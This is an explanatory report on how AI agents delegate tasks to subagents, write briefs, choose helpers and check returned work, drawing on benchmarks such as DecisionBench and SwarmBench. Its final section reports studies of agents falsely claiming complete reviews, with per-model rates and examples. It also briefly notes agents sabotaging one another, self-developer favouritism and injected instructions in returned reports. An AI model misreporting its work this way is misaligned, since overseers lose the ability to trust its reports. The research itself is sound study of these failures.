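# What AI models need in order to delegate tasks and work among other agents

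## How AI agents hand work to one another

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web search or a file editor. Agents increasingly work with other agents. One may start several more and give each a part of its job, or it may have to negotiate with an agent that belongs to somebody else. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, both sell products in which a model starts other agents and hands them work. Dealings between agents that serve different people are at an earlier stage.

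Suppose an employee of a heating company asks an agent for a report on the heat pump market in Poland. The agent starts three more agents. One estimates the size of the market, one collects competitors' products and prices, and one researches subsidies and building rules. From their results, the first agent learns that reliable sales figures cost €6,000. The employee shares a budget of €10,000 with a colleague, whose agent wants €7,000 of it for a customer survey. The two employees' agents have to agree on how to divide the budget.

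### The basic terms

An agent is built around a model, a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text and that reads and writes text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure and price its work in tokens. On its own a model can only write, so to act it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, instructions, memory and ways to reach other agents. When the model writes a request for a web search, the harness runs the search and returns the results, which the model reads before choosing its next step. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation that continues until the agent judges the task complete or finds that it cannot proceed.

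The harness, the software around a model, makes a large difference to how well an agent performs. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the software company LangChain raised the share of completed tasks on the benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by improving the harness without changing the model. Some of what looks like a model's skill at working with other agents may therefore come from the harness.

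A model's context is the text it can read when it acts. It consists of the request, the instructions from the harness, the model's own earlier steps and whatever its tools have returned. A model has general knowledge from its training, but its only information about the current job is in the context. The context has limited space, and the quality of the model's work drops well before that space runs out, because old search results and abandoned ideas bury the few sentences that matter. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, calls this decline "context rot".

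In the example, the employee's agent is an orchestrator. It divides the job, hands out the parts and combines the results. The three agents it starts are subagents, and each works from a brief, the written instructions the orchestrator gives it. The colleague's agent is a peer, an agent of equal standing. The employee's agent can make proposals to it but cannot simply give it orders.

Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should take into account. The orchestrator and its subagents all serve the employee. The colleague's agent has a different principal, which matters more for the budget than any difference in how the two agents work.

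### What delegation means

Computer scientists were writing about delegation between programs long before language models could delegate. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) argued that a theory of delegation is needed to support one of the main notions of an agent, that of something that carries out a task on behalf of someone else. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) informally defined delegation as agent A needing or liking an action of agent B and including it in its own plan. The weakest form requires no agreement, since A may count on something B was going to do anyway. In what they call strict delegation, B knows that A is relying on it and accepts the task.

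Delegation means handing a task to another agent together with some authority and responsibility for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, gives a fuller definition with today's agents in mind. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear, and includes ways for the parties to establish trust. This definition describes an aim. In the researchers' view, existing systems mostly follow simple rules of thumb and cope badly with changes and unexpected failures.

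Delegation begins when another agent takes on a subtask, has permission to do what the subtask requires, and answers for the result. If the employee's agent split its task into three subtasks and did them all itself, it would not have delegated anything. Delegating carries risk because the agent relies on work it did not do itself. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues count matching tasks to abilities and tracking progress as parts of delegation, along with splitting the task.

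Calling a tool also falls short of delegation, because the tool makes no decisions. A currency converter, for example, only converts an amount in zloty to euros. Tomašev and colleagues normally reserve the word "delegation" for tasks too complex for such a subroutine. A subagent that has to estimate the size of the Polish market must choose which sources to trust, whether to count units or revenue, and when to stop searching. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this open delegation and point out that it includes delegating the search for a plan. In closed delegation, the client specifies every action. The boundary between open and closed delegation is gradual, since even an agent with very narrow instructions has to monitor and adjust its own actions as it works.

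### One delegation from start to finish

The employee's agent first has to decide whether to delegate. In the documentation for its multi-agent feature, OpenAI recommends using a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, when the task fits into one short run, or when several agents would compete to change the same thing. None of these conditions applies to the market report. The research on competitors' prices doesn't depend on the research on building rules, and no agent has to edit another's file.

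Next the orchestrator divides the job into market size, competitors and regulation, which overlap only a little. Subsidies drive sales, so the subagents on size and regulation could both read about the same programme. The orchestrator can specify which of them covers subsidies or accept the duplicate reading.

The orchestrator then briefs each subagent, which depends on that brief far more than a human colleague would. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context and does not see the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has read. (The exception is a fork, which inherits the whole conversation.) If the employee mentioned early on that the company sells only to builders of new houses, and the orchestrator leaves this out of the brief, the subagent researching competitors may spend its whole effort on the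 renovation market.

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from June 2025, a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

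Each subagent repeatedly searches and reads in its own context. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the lead agent had to wait for a whole set of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they ran. OpenAI's newer harness lets the orchestrator message a subagent, assign it more work, wait for an update from it or interrupt it. By default, up to three subagents can run at once. In Claude Code, subagents can by default start their own subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation.

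A subagent usually returns a summary, and the orchestrator has not seen the work behind it. If the subagent researching competitors reports that the cheapest rival sells at €4,000, the figure might come from a current price list or a page three years old, or the subagent might have made it up. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the orchestrator can check the result itself, have a third agent check it, leave the checking to the subagent that did the work, or go without a check. The report may also include text from a web page that contains instructions aimed at the orchestrator. Claude Code puts a header above each returned report that marks it as a subagent's output and states that instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user.

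Finally, the orchestrator combines the three reports into one market report. Even if each is sound, one may count heat pumps sold and another heat pumps installed, and the difference will go unnoticed unless the orchestrator compares them. The orchestrator may also find a gap and start another subagent to fill it, as the lead agent in Anthropic's research system can do before it settles on an answer. That system then passes the findings to a separate agent that only matches claims to their sources.

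### Another agent as a tool, another agent as a peer

So far, the orchestrator has controlled its subagents. It created them, supplied most of their information about the job, and can stop them. The employee's agent does not have this control over the colleague's agent, which existed before the budget question came up and may still be there next quarter. The employee's agent cannot see the context of the colleague's agent, which is right, from the colleague's point of view, to seek the €7,000.

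According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), agents work together efficiently to the extent that they can treat one another as tool calls, with well-defined inputs and outputs. They have trouble when they must treat one another as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

Anthropic states the favourable half of this pattern as a general observation, but its experiments mostly concern the unfavourable half. In one, agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other's work. The experiments used only Anthropic's own models, so it is less certain how far the pattern holds for mixed groups. Part of the difficulty is judging whom to believe. Anthropic suggests that models struggle with this because most applications test them in settings where their only aim is to fulfil a user's request, and because they have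 had little exposure to senders who want to exploit them.

"Tool" and "peer" describe the relationship between two agents, so the same model in the same harness can be a subagent in one task and a peer in another. Some arrangements fall in between. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents a feature in which a lead agent creates tasks, while its teammates claim work from a shared list and message each other directly. The agents all serve one user, but nobody specifies in advance what they will say to each other. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default.

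The ideal subagent is more than a pure tool. Falcone and Castelfranchi wanted "a real collaborator, not a simple tool", one that notices when the task as given will not serve the client and proposes something better. If the Polish subsidy ended last month, the subagent on regulation should report that, even though it was asked only for the amount. Falcone and Castelfranchi also saw that such initiative makes the result less likely to be exactly what the client asked for.

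### Why use several agents

Using more agents takes more tokens and so costs more. In Anthropic's figures from 2025, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents used about fifteen times as many as a chat. The most obvious benefit is speed, since subagents can read at the same time. Running subagents and their searches in parallel cut the time Anthropic's research system took on complex questions by up to 90%.

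A second benefit is that each agent has its own context. The subagent on regulation may read two hundred pages and return one page, which leaves room in the orchestrator's context for the employee's request and the decisions that follow from it.

Agents can also differ in skill and price. *Delegent* (Lin, 2026) keeps an expensive model in charge of every task but has it hand easier pieces, such as running tests or searching a collection of documents, to a small model on the user's own hardware. This cut spending on the expensive model by 67% on long programming tasks and 59% on search tasks, with no loss in performance.

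These advantages are all practical, and a better single agent can reduce them. Zhang (2026) found in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that parallel subagents raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly drawn programming tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost, though they helped more on hard ones. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that business customers can often do without some of their subagents. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent that loaded extra instructions only as needed often produced better work than a design with subagents, and was often faster and cheaper.

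However capable the employee's agent becomes, the colleague is a different principal, who will still have plans for the same €10,000 and an agent to pursue them. The two people could share a single agent, which researchers call a coordinator in experiments that compare this arrangement with one agent per user. But a coordinator still has to weigh the two people's wishes against each other and keep each person's confidences.

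An agent needs several abilities to manage a delegated job, from writing the first brief to settling the budget, and researchers can test these abilities separately. It must judge what to delegate and to whom, write instructions that a newcomer can follow, then check the returned work and fit it together. It must grant enough authority for each task but no more, and track who is responsible for what. It must also divide work with peers on a shared goal when no one is in charge, and negotiate with agents that serve other people, using discretion and some suspicion.

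Developers have to find out what a job gains from using more agents, up to a swarm, which is a large group of agents working on it at the same time. They also have to find out how to train models to delegate and work with other agents, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. How fast they succeed will depend partly on how much research goes into coordination compared with making single models more intelligent.

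## Deciding what to delegate, to whom, and with what instructions

Before the employee's agent hands over part of the market report, it has to judge whether a subagent would do that part well enough to justify the extra resources. The report is an easy case because its parts are large and separate. Most steps in an agent's work are much smaller, and writing instructions for some of them takes longer than doing them.

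### A rule for delegating

An agent should delegate a task when it expects to gain more that way than by doing the task itself. The expected gain is the chance of success times the value of the task, minus the costs. With V for the value and p for the chance of success, the agent should delegate when

p(helper) × V − (running + briefing + checking) > p(self) × V − own running cost

A helper is any model or agent that could take the task. Delegating a task to one involves briefing it (writing its instructions), running it (which uses tokens), and checking its work (deciding whether to accept the result).

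Suppose a good estimate of the Polish market is worth 100 to the employee, in the same unit as the costs. The orchestrator would succeed 70% of the time at a cost of 10. A subagent with better tools for market statistics would succeed 85% of the time at a total cost of 16, with 10 for running it, 3 for writing its brief and 3 for checking its work.

| Option | Chance of success | Total cost | Expected gain |
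|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator does the task | 70% | 10 | 60 |
| Subagent with a clear brief | 85% | 16 | 69 |
| Subagent with a vague brief | 70% | 16 | 54 |

In the last row, the brief omits that the company sells only to builders of new houses, so the subagent measures the wrong market more often. This makes delegating worse than doing the task alone, even though the subagent and the task are the same as before.

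Since delegating costs 6 more, the subagent has to succeed at least 76% of the time to break even. Even at 85%, delegating is better only for tasks worth more than 40. On a task worth 20, the orchestrator would gain 4 by working alone and 1 by delegating. A weaker helper can still be a good choice if it is cheap enough. One that succeeds 65% of the time at a total cost of 3 gains 62, compared with the orchestrator's 60. Lin's *Delegent* saves money this way when it passes easy pieces to a small local model.

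The rule is a simplification. It counts a failed task as worth nothing, but a wrong figure that reaches the employee can do harm. It also leaves out the time saved when several agents work at once and the context space the orchestrator saves when a subagent does the reading. An orchestrator can include these factors if it can estimate them.

The hard part is making good estimates. An agent first needs to know its own limits. If the orchestrator in the example mistakenly believed it would succeed 90% of the time, it would expect to gain 80 and keep the task. It would actually gain 60 on average, when it could have gained 69 by delegating. An agent also needs to know how good each available helper is at this kind of task and what each option will cost.

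Costs are easy to misjudge because a model rereads its whole context at every step. Providers charge less for text they have already stored, but they charge for it again with each call. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this rereading made up as much as 73% of the cost in the longest sessions analysed.

At the listed prices for Claude Opus 5.5, rereading a context of 100,000 tokens costs about 2.2 cents, so thirty searches in such a session cost 66 cents in rereading alone. In a subagent whose context averages 20,000 tokens, the same searches would cost about 13 cents, plus about 7 cents to load Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions. For two searches, the main session is cheaper, at about 4 cents compared with 8 in the subagent.

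### Choosing a helper

In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models choose helpers when nobody assigns the roles in advance. Each of 11 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as orchestrator on three existing sets of tasks. GAIA contains questions that require web search and other tools, τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and a set from the Berkeley function-calling benchmark (BFCL) requires long sequences of correct tool calls. An orchestrator could do everything itself or send subtasks to the other models, up to ten times per task. The helper saw only the text of the subtask.

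The researchers first ran every model on a fifth of the tasks and recorded how often it succeeded at each of seven skills, such as finding information or calculating. From these records they built a profile of each model, listing the success rates and costs that the delegation rule needs. Claude Opus 4.7's profile listed an 82% success rate at following a company's policy, at 7 cents per success, and 55% at handling long inputs, at $1.96 per success. These figures came from only 11 and 22 cases, respectively.

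The orchestrators worked on the remaining tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs. In the first, they knew only the other models' names. In the other four, they could also look up the models' profiles, and in three of those, their instructions already included the profile information. The researchers counted how often an orchestrator picked the model with the best record on the relevant skill.

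| Information about the other models | Delegations that went to the best helper |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Developers' claims and public rankings, in the instructions | 7.5% |
| Summaries of earlier runs by two other AI models, in the instructions | 15.5% |
| Success rates from earlier runs, in the instructions | 20.8% |
| Success rates from earlier runs, only on request | 29.5% |

Choosing at random among ten other models would find the best one about 10% of the time. Orchestrators given only the models' names did little better, and published claims about the models made their choices slightly worse than names alone. Records of actual results helped, especially when the orchestrator had to look them up, which raised the rate to 29.5%. Gao, Wang and colleagues suspect that a list in the instructions prompts a model to pick a familiar name, whereas looking up profiles makes it compare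 them. However, the 29.5% is based on only 122 delegations. Orchestrators also delegated less often in that condition, so they may have handed over different kinds of subtasks.

Some models favoured helpers from their own developer. GPT-5.5 sent more than a third of its 52 delegations to GPT-5.4, the only other OpenAI model available, compared with the tenth expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash and two DeepSeek models chose their own developer's models 1.5 to 1.9 times as often as expected by chance. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own developer's models slightly less often than expected by chance.

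Choosing better helpers did not raise average scores. On GAIA, orchestrators scored 40.7% with names only and 40.8% when they could look up success rates, and none of the differences on the three sets was statistically reliable. The models seldom delegated, so better choices could affect only a small share of the tasks. Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash's score on GAIA rose from 40.6% to 57.1% when it could look up profiles, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.5 to 6.8 points lower with every kind of information. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

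They also estimated how much perfect choices would raise scores, by assuming that each task went in full to the model with the best record on the skill it mainly required. The estimated gain was 15 to 31 percentage points. This is an optimistic ceiling, since it assumes that success on earlier tasks carries over to new ones. Much of the gain comes from weak models handing everything to strong ones. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17% on GAIA and could have reached 80% by this estimate, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 93%, had almost nothing to gain. With a score that low, MiniMax-M2.5 should have delegated nearly every question, but it either did not do so or chose its helpers badly.

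### Managing a team of helpers

*DecisionBench* lets the model do the work itself, but *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) requires it to delegate, in order to test how well models manage subagents. The orchestrator could not use the tools or solve the task itself, and the harness hid part of the material from it. It had to create subagents and give each one a role, tools, instructions and one of six small models. *SwarmBench* tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, 50 for each of eight kinds of task.

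GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, averaging 50.5 out of 100 and placing first on six of the eight tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed with 43.5, and the small model Qwen3-30b-a3b came last with 25.2. All the orchestrators used the same six helpers, so these gaps reflect how well each orchestrator divided the work, assigned it and combined the results.

Scores varied even more between tasks than between models. GPT-5.4 scored 88 at batch downloading, where subagents had to collect about 11 files from pages full of drafts and duplicates with similar names. It scored only 10 on a treasure hunt, which was still the best result on that task. In the hunt, the orchestrator stays at its base and sends scouts and carriers across a hidden map. A scout must find a key before it can open the matching chest, and the chest counts only once a carrier brings it back to base. Each discovery changes what the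 subagents should do next, so the orchestrator cannot settle the division of work at the start. The small helper models may also have contributed to the low scores.

The researchers also had a language model grade how the orchestrators worked. It gave them lower marks for combining results than for dividing the job or delegating the parts. Its grades correlated fairly well with a human's, at 0.68 to 0.79.

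In a second experiment, a model used GPT-5.4's earlier runs to write three kinds of notes for the orchestrator: general workflows, practical tips, and cards describing how each helper had performed. With these notes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 at finding the cause of software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 at writing long surveys. Removing the cards lowered the average over four tasks by 2.5 points, more than removing the tips (1.8) or the workflows (1.2).

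The original descriptions of the helpers came from public information, so this result fits *DecisionBench*. In both experiments, orchestrators benefited from a record of what their helpers had done. But such experience can be specific to one kind of task. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received notes from other tasks, its score on broad web searches fell from 19.1 to as low as 11.4.

Developers have since released stronger models than those in either benchmark, so the scores are dated. The need for records will probably last longer, because a model cannot learn in training how helpers released afterward perform.

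### Dividing the job

An orchestrator can delegate several parts of a task at once only if they do not depend on each other's results. Suppose a report requires 20 minutes of research on market size, 30 on competitors and 15 on regulation, plus 10 minutes to combine the results. One agent would need 75 minutes. With three subagents working in parallel, the report would take 40, because the orchestrator must wait for the slowest one before combining the results. Competitor research and combining form the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines the finishing time, so halving the time for regulation would not make the report ready sooner.

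Now suppose the competitor research should cover only heat pumps that qualify for the Polish subsidy. If that research waits for the full report on regulation, the job takes 55 minutes. But it needs only the list of eligible models, which takes three minutes to find. If the orchestrator looks up the list itself and then starts all three subagents, the job takes 43 minutes.

An orchestrator should usually do an urgent step itself if the rest of the job can't continue without it. Handing a blocking lookup to a subagent, for example, would be slower because the orchestrator would have to write a brief and read a report while everything else waited. Delegation saves time when other useful work can continue in the meantime.

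Practitioners have reached similar rules, though the two sources discussed here include no measurements. In one developer's published project notes, the main agent handles the critical path and final validation itself, and preferably delegates side work that its next step doesn't depend on. Before starting, each subagent also needs an explicit limit on what it may change. The *root agent prompt*, a third-party copy of instructions for an orchestrator in OpenAI's Codex, directs the agent to keep looking for unblocked work and to close subagents that are no longer on the critical path.

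In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues measured how much time agents save by working in parallel. They divided the total time of all model and tool calls in a job by the time that actually passed, so a result of 3 means that overlapping work cut the time to a third. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time. The researchers conclude that the saving depends on avoiding needless waiting and repeated work.

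The job itself also limits how much can run in parallel. Park and colleagues took recorded runs of coding and document search tasks and had GPT-6 Luna mark which earlier steps each step depended on. In the shortest runs, which had a chain of 7 dependent steps, an average of 1.3 calls could run at once. In the longest, which had a chain of 23, the average was 2.7. If all calls took equally long, even an unlimited number of helpers could cut the time for the longest runs only to a little over a third of what it would take to make the calls one by one. Market research may divide more easily than these tasks, since its parts often rely on separate sources.

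Subtasks can be independent and still duplicate work. If one subagent collects competitors' products and another collects their prices, both will read the same manufacturers' pages. Splitting the work by manufacturer avoids this, provided both subagents record prices the same way. The grading instructions for *SwarmBench* list related mistakes, such as a plan to "analyze everything" or one that includes the same subproblem under two names.

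### Writing the brief

A subagent's chance of success depends heavily on its brief. Because it normally starts with a fresh context, a brief that omits earlier findings leads to repeated work. Suppose the orchestrator has already found price lists from two manufacturers and discovered that a popular comparison site is three years out of date. It then starts a subagent with the instruction "Research competitors' heat pump prices in Poland". The subagent, which may well be the same model, tries the same obvious searches, opens the same comparison site and finds the same two price lists, because nothing in its context shows that this work has been done. The orchestrator gets the same result again and might even mistake it for independent confirmation.

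In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that subagents with bare instructions tended to search aimlessly or reinvestigate confirmed facts. So they designed a harness for research agents that requires the orchestrator to write each brief as if for a new colleague joining the investigation. The brief describes the subtask and why it matters to the larger question, then what the orchestrator has established, what remains uncertain, and which leads it has tried or ruled out. It must distinguish guesses from confirmed facts, since the subagent has no other way to tell which is which.

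The harness also shapes the choice of what to delegate. It directs the orchestrator to pass on searches that take many steps and to do quick ones itself. Decisions about the direction of the research stay with the orchestrator, because no subagent sees the whole investigation. Subagents must cite a source for every important conclusion. (The researchers later used transcripts from this harness to train a smaller model.)

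On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 in an ordinary research harness, 50.0 when it also had a tool for starting subagents, and 57.7 with the full set of instructions. The tool alone made a difference of about five questions, which could easily be chance. The instructions added considerably more, but they changed the briefs, the citations and the encouragement to delegate all at once. The model also started more subagents, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of better briefs.

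A brief that Lan and colleagues reproduce from one run shows that a narrow task can need little background. The question was about an Australian motorway, and all three subagents had named the same road. The orchestrator noticed that the consortium building the road was not the one that had built a railway section mentioned in the question, though the company Fulton Hogan belonged to both. It asked a new subagent whether Fulton Hogan had led the railway consortium, whether it led the motorway one, and who the other members were. The brief included names, a date and suggested searches, but not the original question or the leads already ruled out. The subagent still returned a detailed answer with sources. These omissions would probably have done more harm in an open-ended search.

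Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, proposes that any instruction to an agent cover outcome, context, boundaries and evidence. *SearchSwarm* is most specific about context. The following brief for the subagent that researches competitors draws on both.

| Part of the brief | Poor brief | Good brief |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Research competitors' heat pump prices in Poland. | Find the current models and prices of air-to-water heat pumps that competitors sell for new houses in Poland. |
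| Purpose | Left out | Our company sells only to builders of new houses and will use the prices to decide whether it can compete. |
| Established | Left out | Manufacturers A and B have current price lists. I have recorded their prices, so you need not look for them again. |
| Uncertain | Left out | I suspect, but have not confirmed, that manufacturer C's prices include installation. |
| Ruled out | Left out | The largest comparison site shows prices from three years ago. |
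| Boundaries | Left out | Skip the renovation market. Another subagent covers subsidies. Do not contact sellers or buy reports. |
| Evidence and format | Left out | For each model, give the output in kilowatts, the price in zloty before tax, the date of the price and a link. Leave unknown prices blank. |

The good brief adds well under 300 words. Those words cost about a cent at the price Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5's output, far less than a subagent's wasted search. Noticing what to include is difficult because everything a newcomer lacks is already in the orchestrator's context, where nothing marks it as missing from the brief.

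The last row specifies what the subagent should return. The documentation for Nous Research's Hermes Agent, another harness, recommends requiring only the fields the orchestrator will read. If the format required a price for every model, a subagent might make one up, so the example allows blanks.

Copying the orchestrator's whole conversation into every brief would not solve the problem, because it would cause context rot and make every step cost more. *DecisionBench* compared putting about 30 lines on the other models into the orchestrator's instructions with offering the same information on request. Putting it in the instructions did not reliably improve scores for any of the 33 combinations of model and task set, and it lowered them for four.

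For some tasks, the orchestrator should also deliberately withhold information. If it wants a second opinion on its estimate of the market, a subagent that has read its reasoning is more likely to repeat that reasoning. Soldani warns that a carelessly created subagent can inherit the conversation it is supposed to audit independently.

### When one agent is enough

When an orchestrator delegates a task, it summarizes what the other agent needs to know in a brief, and the other agent summarizes its work in a report. Either summary can leave out something important. If a task draws on much of what the orchestrator knows, the orchestrator must therefore write a long brief or accept a lower chance of success. It is better off doing many such tasks itself.

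In October 2026, Anthropic advised business customers to consider merging subagents back into their main agent. Companies often gave each team or type of problem its own subagent, until the system resembled their organisation chart. One company with a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service struggled to keep a consistent tone and made customers wait longer. Other designs first classified the customer's request, then sent it through a fixed series of steps and separate branches. Anthropic often said that the model no longer needed most of this structure, and that clear instructions, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most of the use.

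The single agent that replaces the subagents loads the rules for returns only when a customer asks about a return, and it still has access to the earlier conversation. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the advice, lists several problems this avoids: handovers lose details, teams build overlapping subagents with no clear owner, and each team tests its own part while nobody measures the overall result. One company found the single agent about twice as fast as its previous system.

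A second reason to remove structure is that models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) argues that every harness contains assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions go out of date. A subagent that once made up for a model's weakness may later be an unnecessary expense.

Park and colleagues found support for this on 100 software tasks. With the newer models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, a bare harness with a single tool had about the same success rate as Claude Code and Codex, which often cost twice as much. This result contrasts with LangChain's large gain from a better harness, and it leaves open whether the *SearchSwarm* instructions would help a current model as much as they helped DeepSeek V3.2.

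*Building an internal agent*, a series on developing an agent for a company, describes a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its author often thought the agent needed subagents but always found an alternative that felt more natural, until eventually building them and finding a use for them.

Anthropic words its advice generally but bases it on comparisons at several unnamed companies, mostly with agents that serve customers or employees. A conversation about a late delivery is short, and each answer depends on the one before, so subagents add little. Anthropic still recommends them when a long context measurably harms the agent's work, when several tasks can run in parallel and nobody needs their contexts afterwards, or when one agent struggles with conflicting instructions or too many tools. It also uses them to verify work and to keep permissions separate.

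Tasks that require a lot of reading but produce a short answer fit those conditions well. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer adding a feature to a large codebase. Along the way, the agent has to find an existing function for formatting dates and trace how another service handles logins. Neither search requires knowledge of the whole project, and the main agent needs only the result.

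To estimate how much separate contexts could save, Park and colleagues replayed recorded runs as if each step carried only the context it depended on. Costs fell by 2% in the shortest runs and by 30% in the longest. These figures are upper limits for those runs, because the replay leaves out the cost of writing briefs and reports. Separate contexts can also improve quality. In *SwarmBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 with subagents beat a single agent with the same budget on three of four tasks.

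In the market report, regulation is a good part to delegate, since it takes a lot of reading but requires only a few facts about the company. The orchestrator should write the final recommendation itself, because the recommendation depends on all three reports and on everything the employee has said about the company's plans. To delegate it, the orchestrator would have to put most of its context into the brief.

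## Checking and combining the work that comes back

When the three subagents return their parts of the market report, the orchestrator knows how they did the work only from what they tell it. A subagent that opened only 12 of the 40 manufacturers' price lists could say it went through all of them, and the orchestrator couldn't tell from the claim alone that it was false.

Agents often report more than they have done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the error, 69% of the disputed claims overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real progress. One agent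 passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project. Clearing up such a case took a median of three further messages from the user and 22 responses from the agent.

### How often agents overclaim

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents report work they did not do. The researchers gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, each with 100 to 519 files. The jobs were a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure, a decision on releasing a payment service, a review of mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, or a backup job that reported success while failing. They first confirmed that a model could find every defect when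 it saw only the relevant files.

Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as opened if the agent or one of its subagents saw at least one line that appeared in no other file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete review with the list of files the agent had opened. When the researchers repeated this judgement eight times, the verdicts all agreed for 91% of the reviews.

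Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely reported that its review was complete. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it disclosed it. The instructions neither required nor forbade the use of subagents, so the runs also show how often each model delegated unprompted.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews that falsely claimed to be complete | Incomplete reviews that made a false claim or hid the gap | Runs with unprompted delegation |
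|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 83% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 75% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 95% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 76% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 85% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 65% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 67% | 74% |
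| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 82% | 53% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proofs, reported that it had read them all in full, and missed all three planted errors. GPT-5.6 Terra's report was more subtly misleading. It truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payment service, but it had opened only 136 of them. In one of its runs, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the unread ones as the main gap in its findings.

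When agents falsely claimed that a review was complete, they missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% when they had opened every file. When they admitted a gap, they missed 77%, but they had warned the reader. The researchers deliberately made the jobs demanding and adjusted them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates do not apply to agents' work in general and may put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

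When Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 left a review incomplete, they falsely claimed to have finished it in 56% of the cases with subagents and 74% of those without. Delegation may not explain this gap, because the models chose when to delegate and did so more often on some jobs than on others. They could have delegated mostly on jobs where they would have overclaimed less anyway.

Comparing models does not show cause either, because they differ in training and often in harness. Opus 5's zero may even come from the harness. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report that the version of Claude Code they tested instructed Opus 5, and no other model, not to call subagents unless the user asked. According to the news report *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as better at delegating without instructions.

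To isolate the effect of delegation, the researchers ran another 1,200 reviews with six of the models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the agents reported 70% of the planted defects instead of 50%, and they left 195 of 600 reviews incomplete instead of 342. Incomplete reviews were misleading more often when subagents were used, 94% of the time instead of 81%. But because far fewer reviews were incomplete, the share of all reviews that were misleading fell from 46% to about 31%. An orchestrator can therefore expect more thorough work from subagents, but it still has to check whether anything is missing.

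### Ways to check

| Check | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Writing the test, then very little per run | Anything the test does not cover |
| Formal proof | Writing the proof in a form a computer can check | A statement that differs from the one the user wanted |
| Spot check | Redoing a few items | Rare errors |
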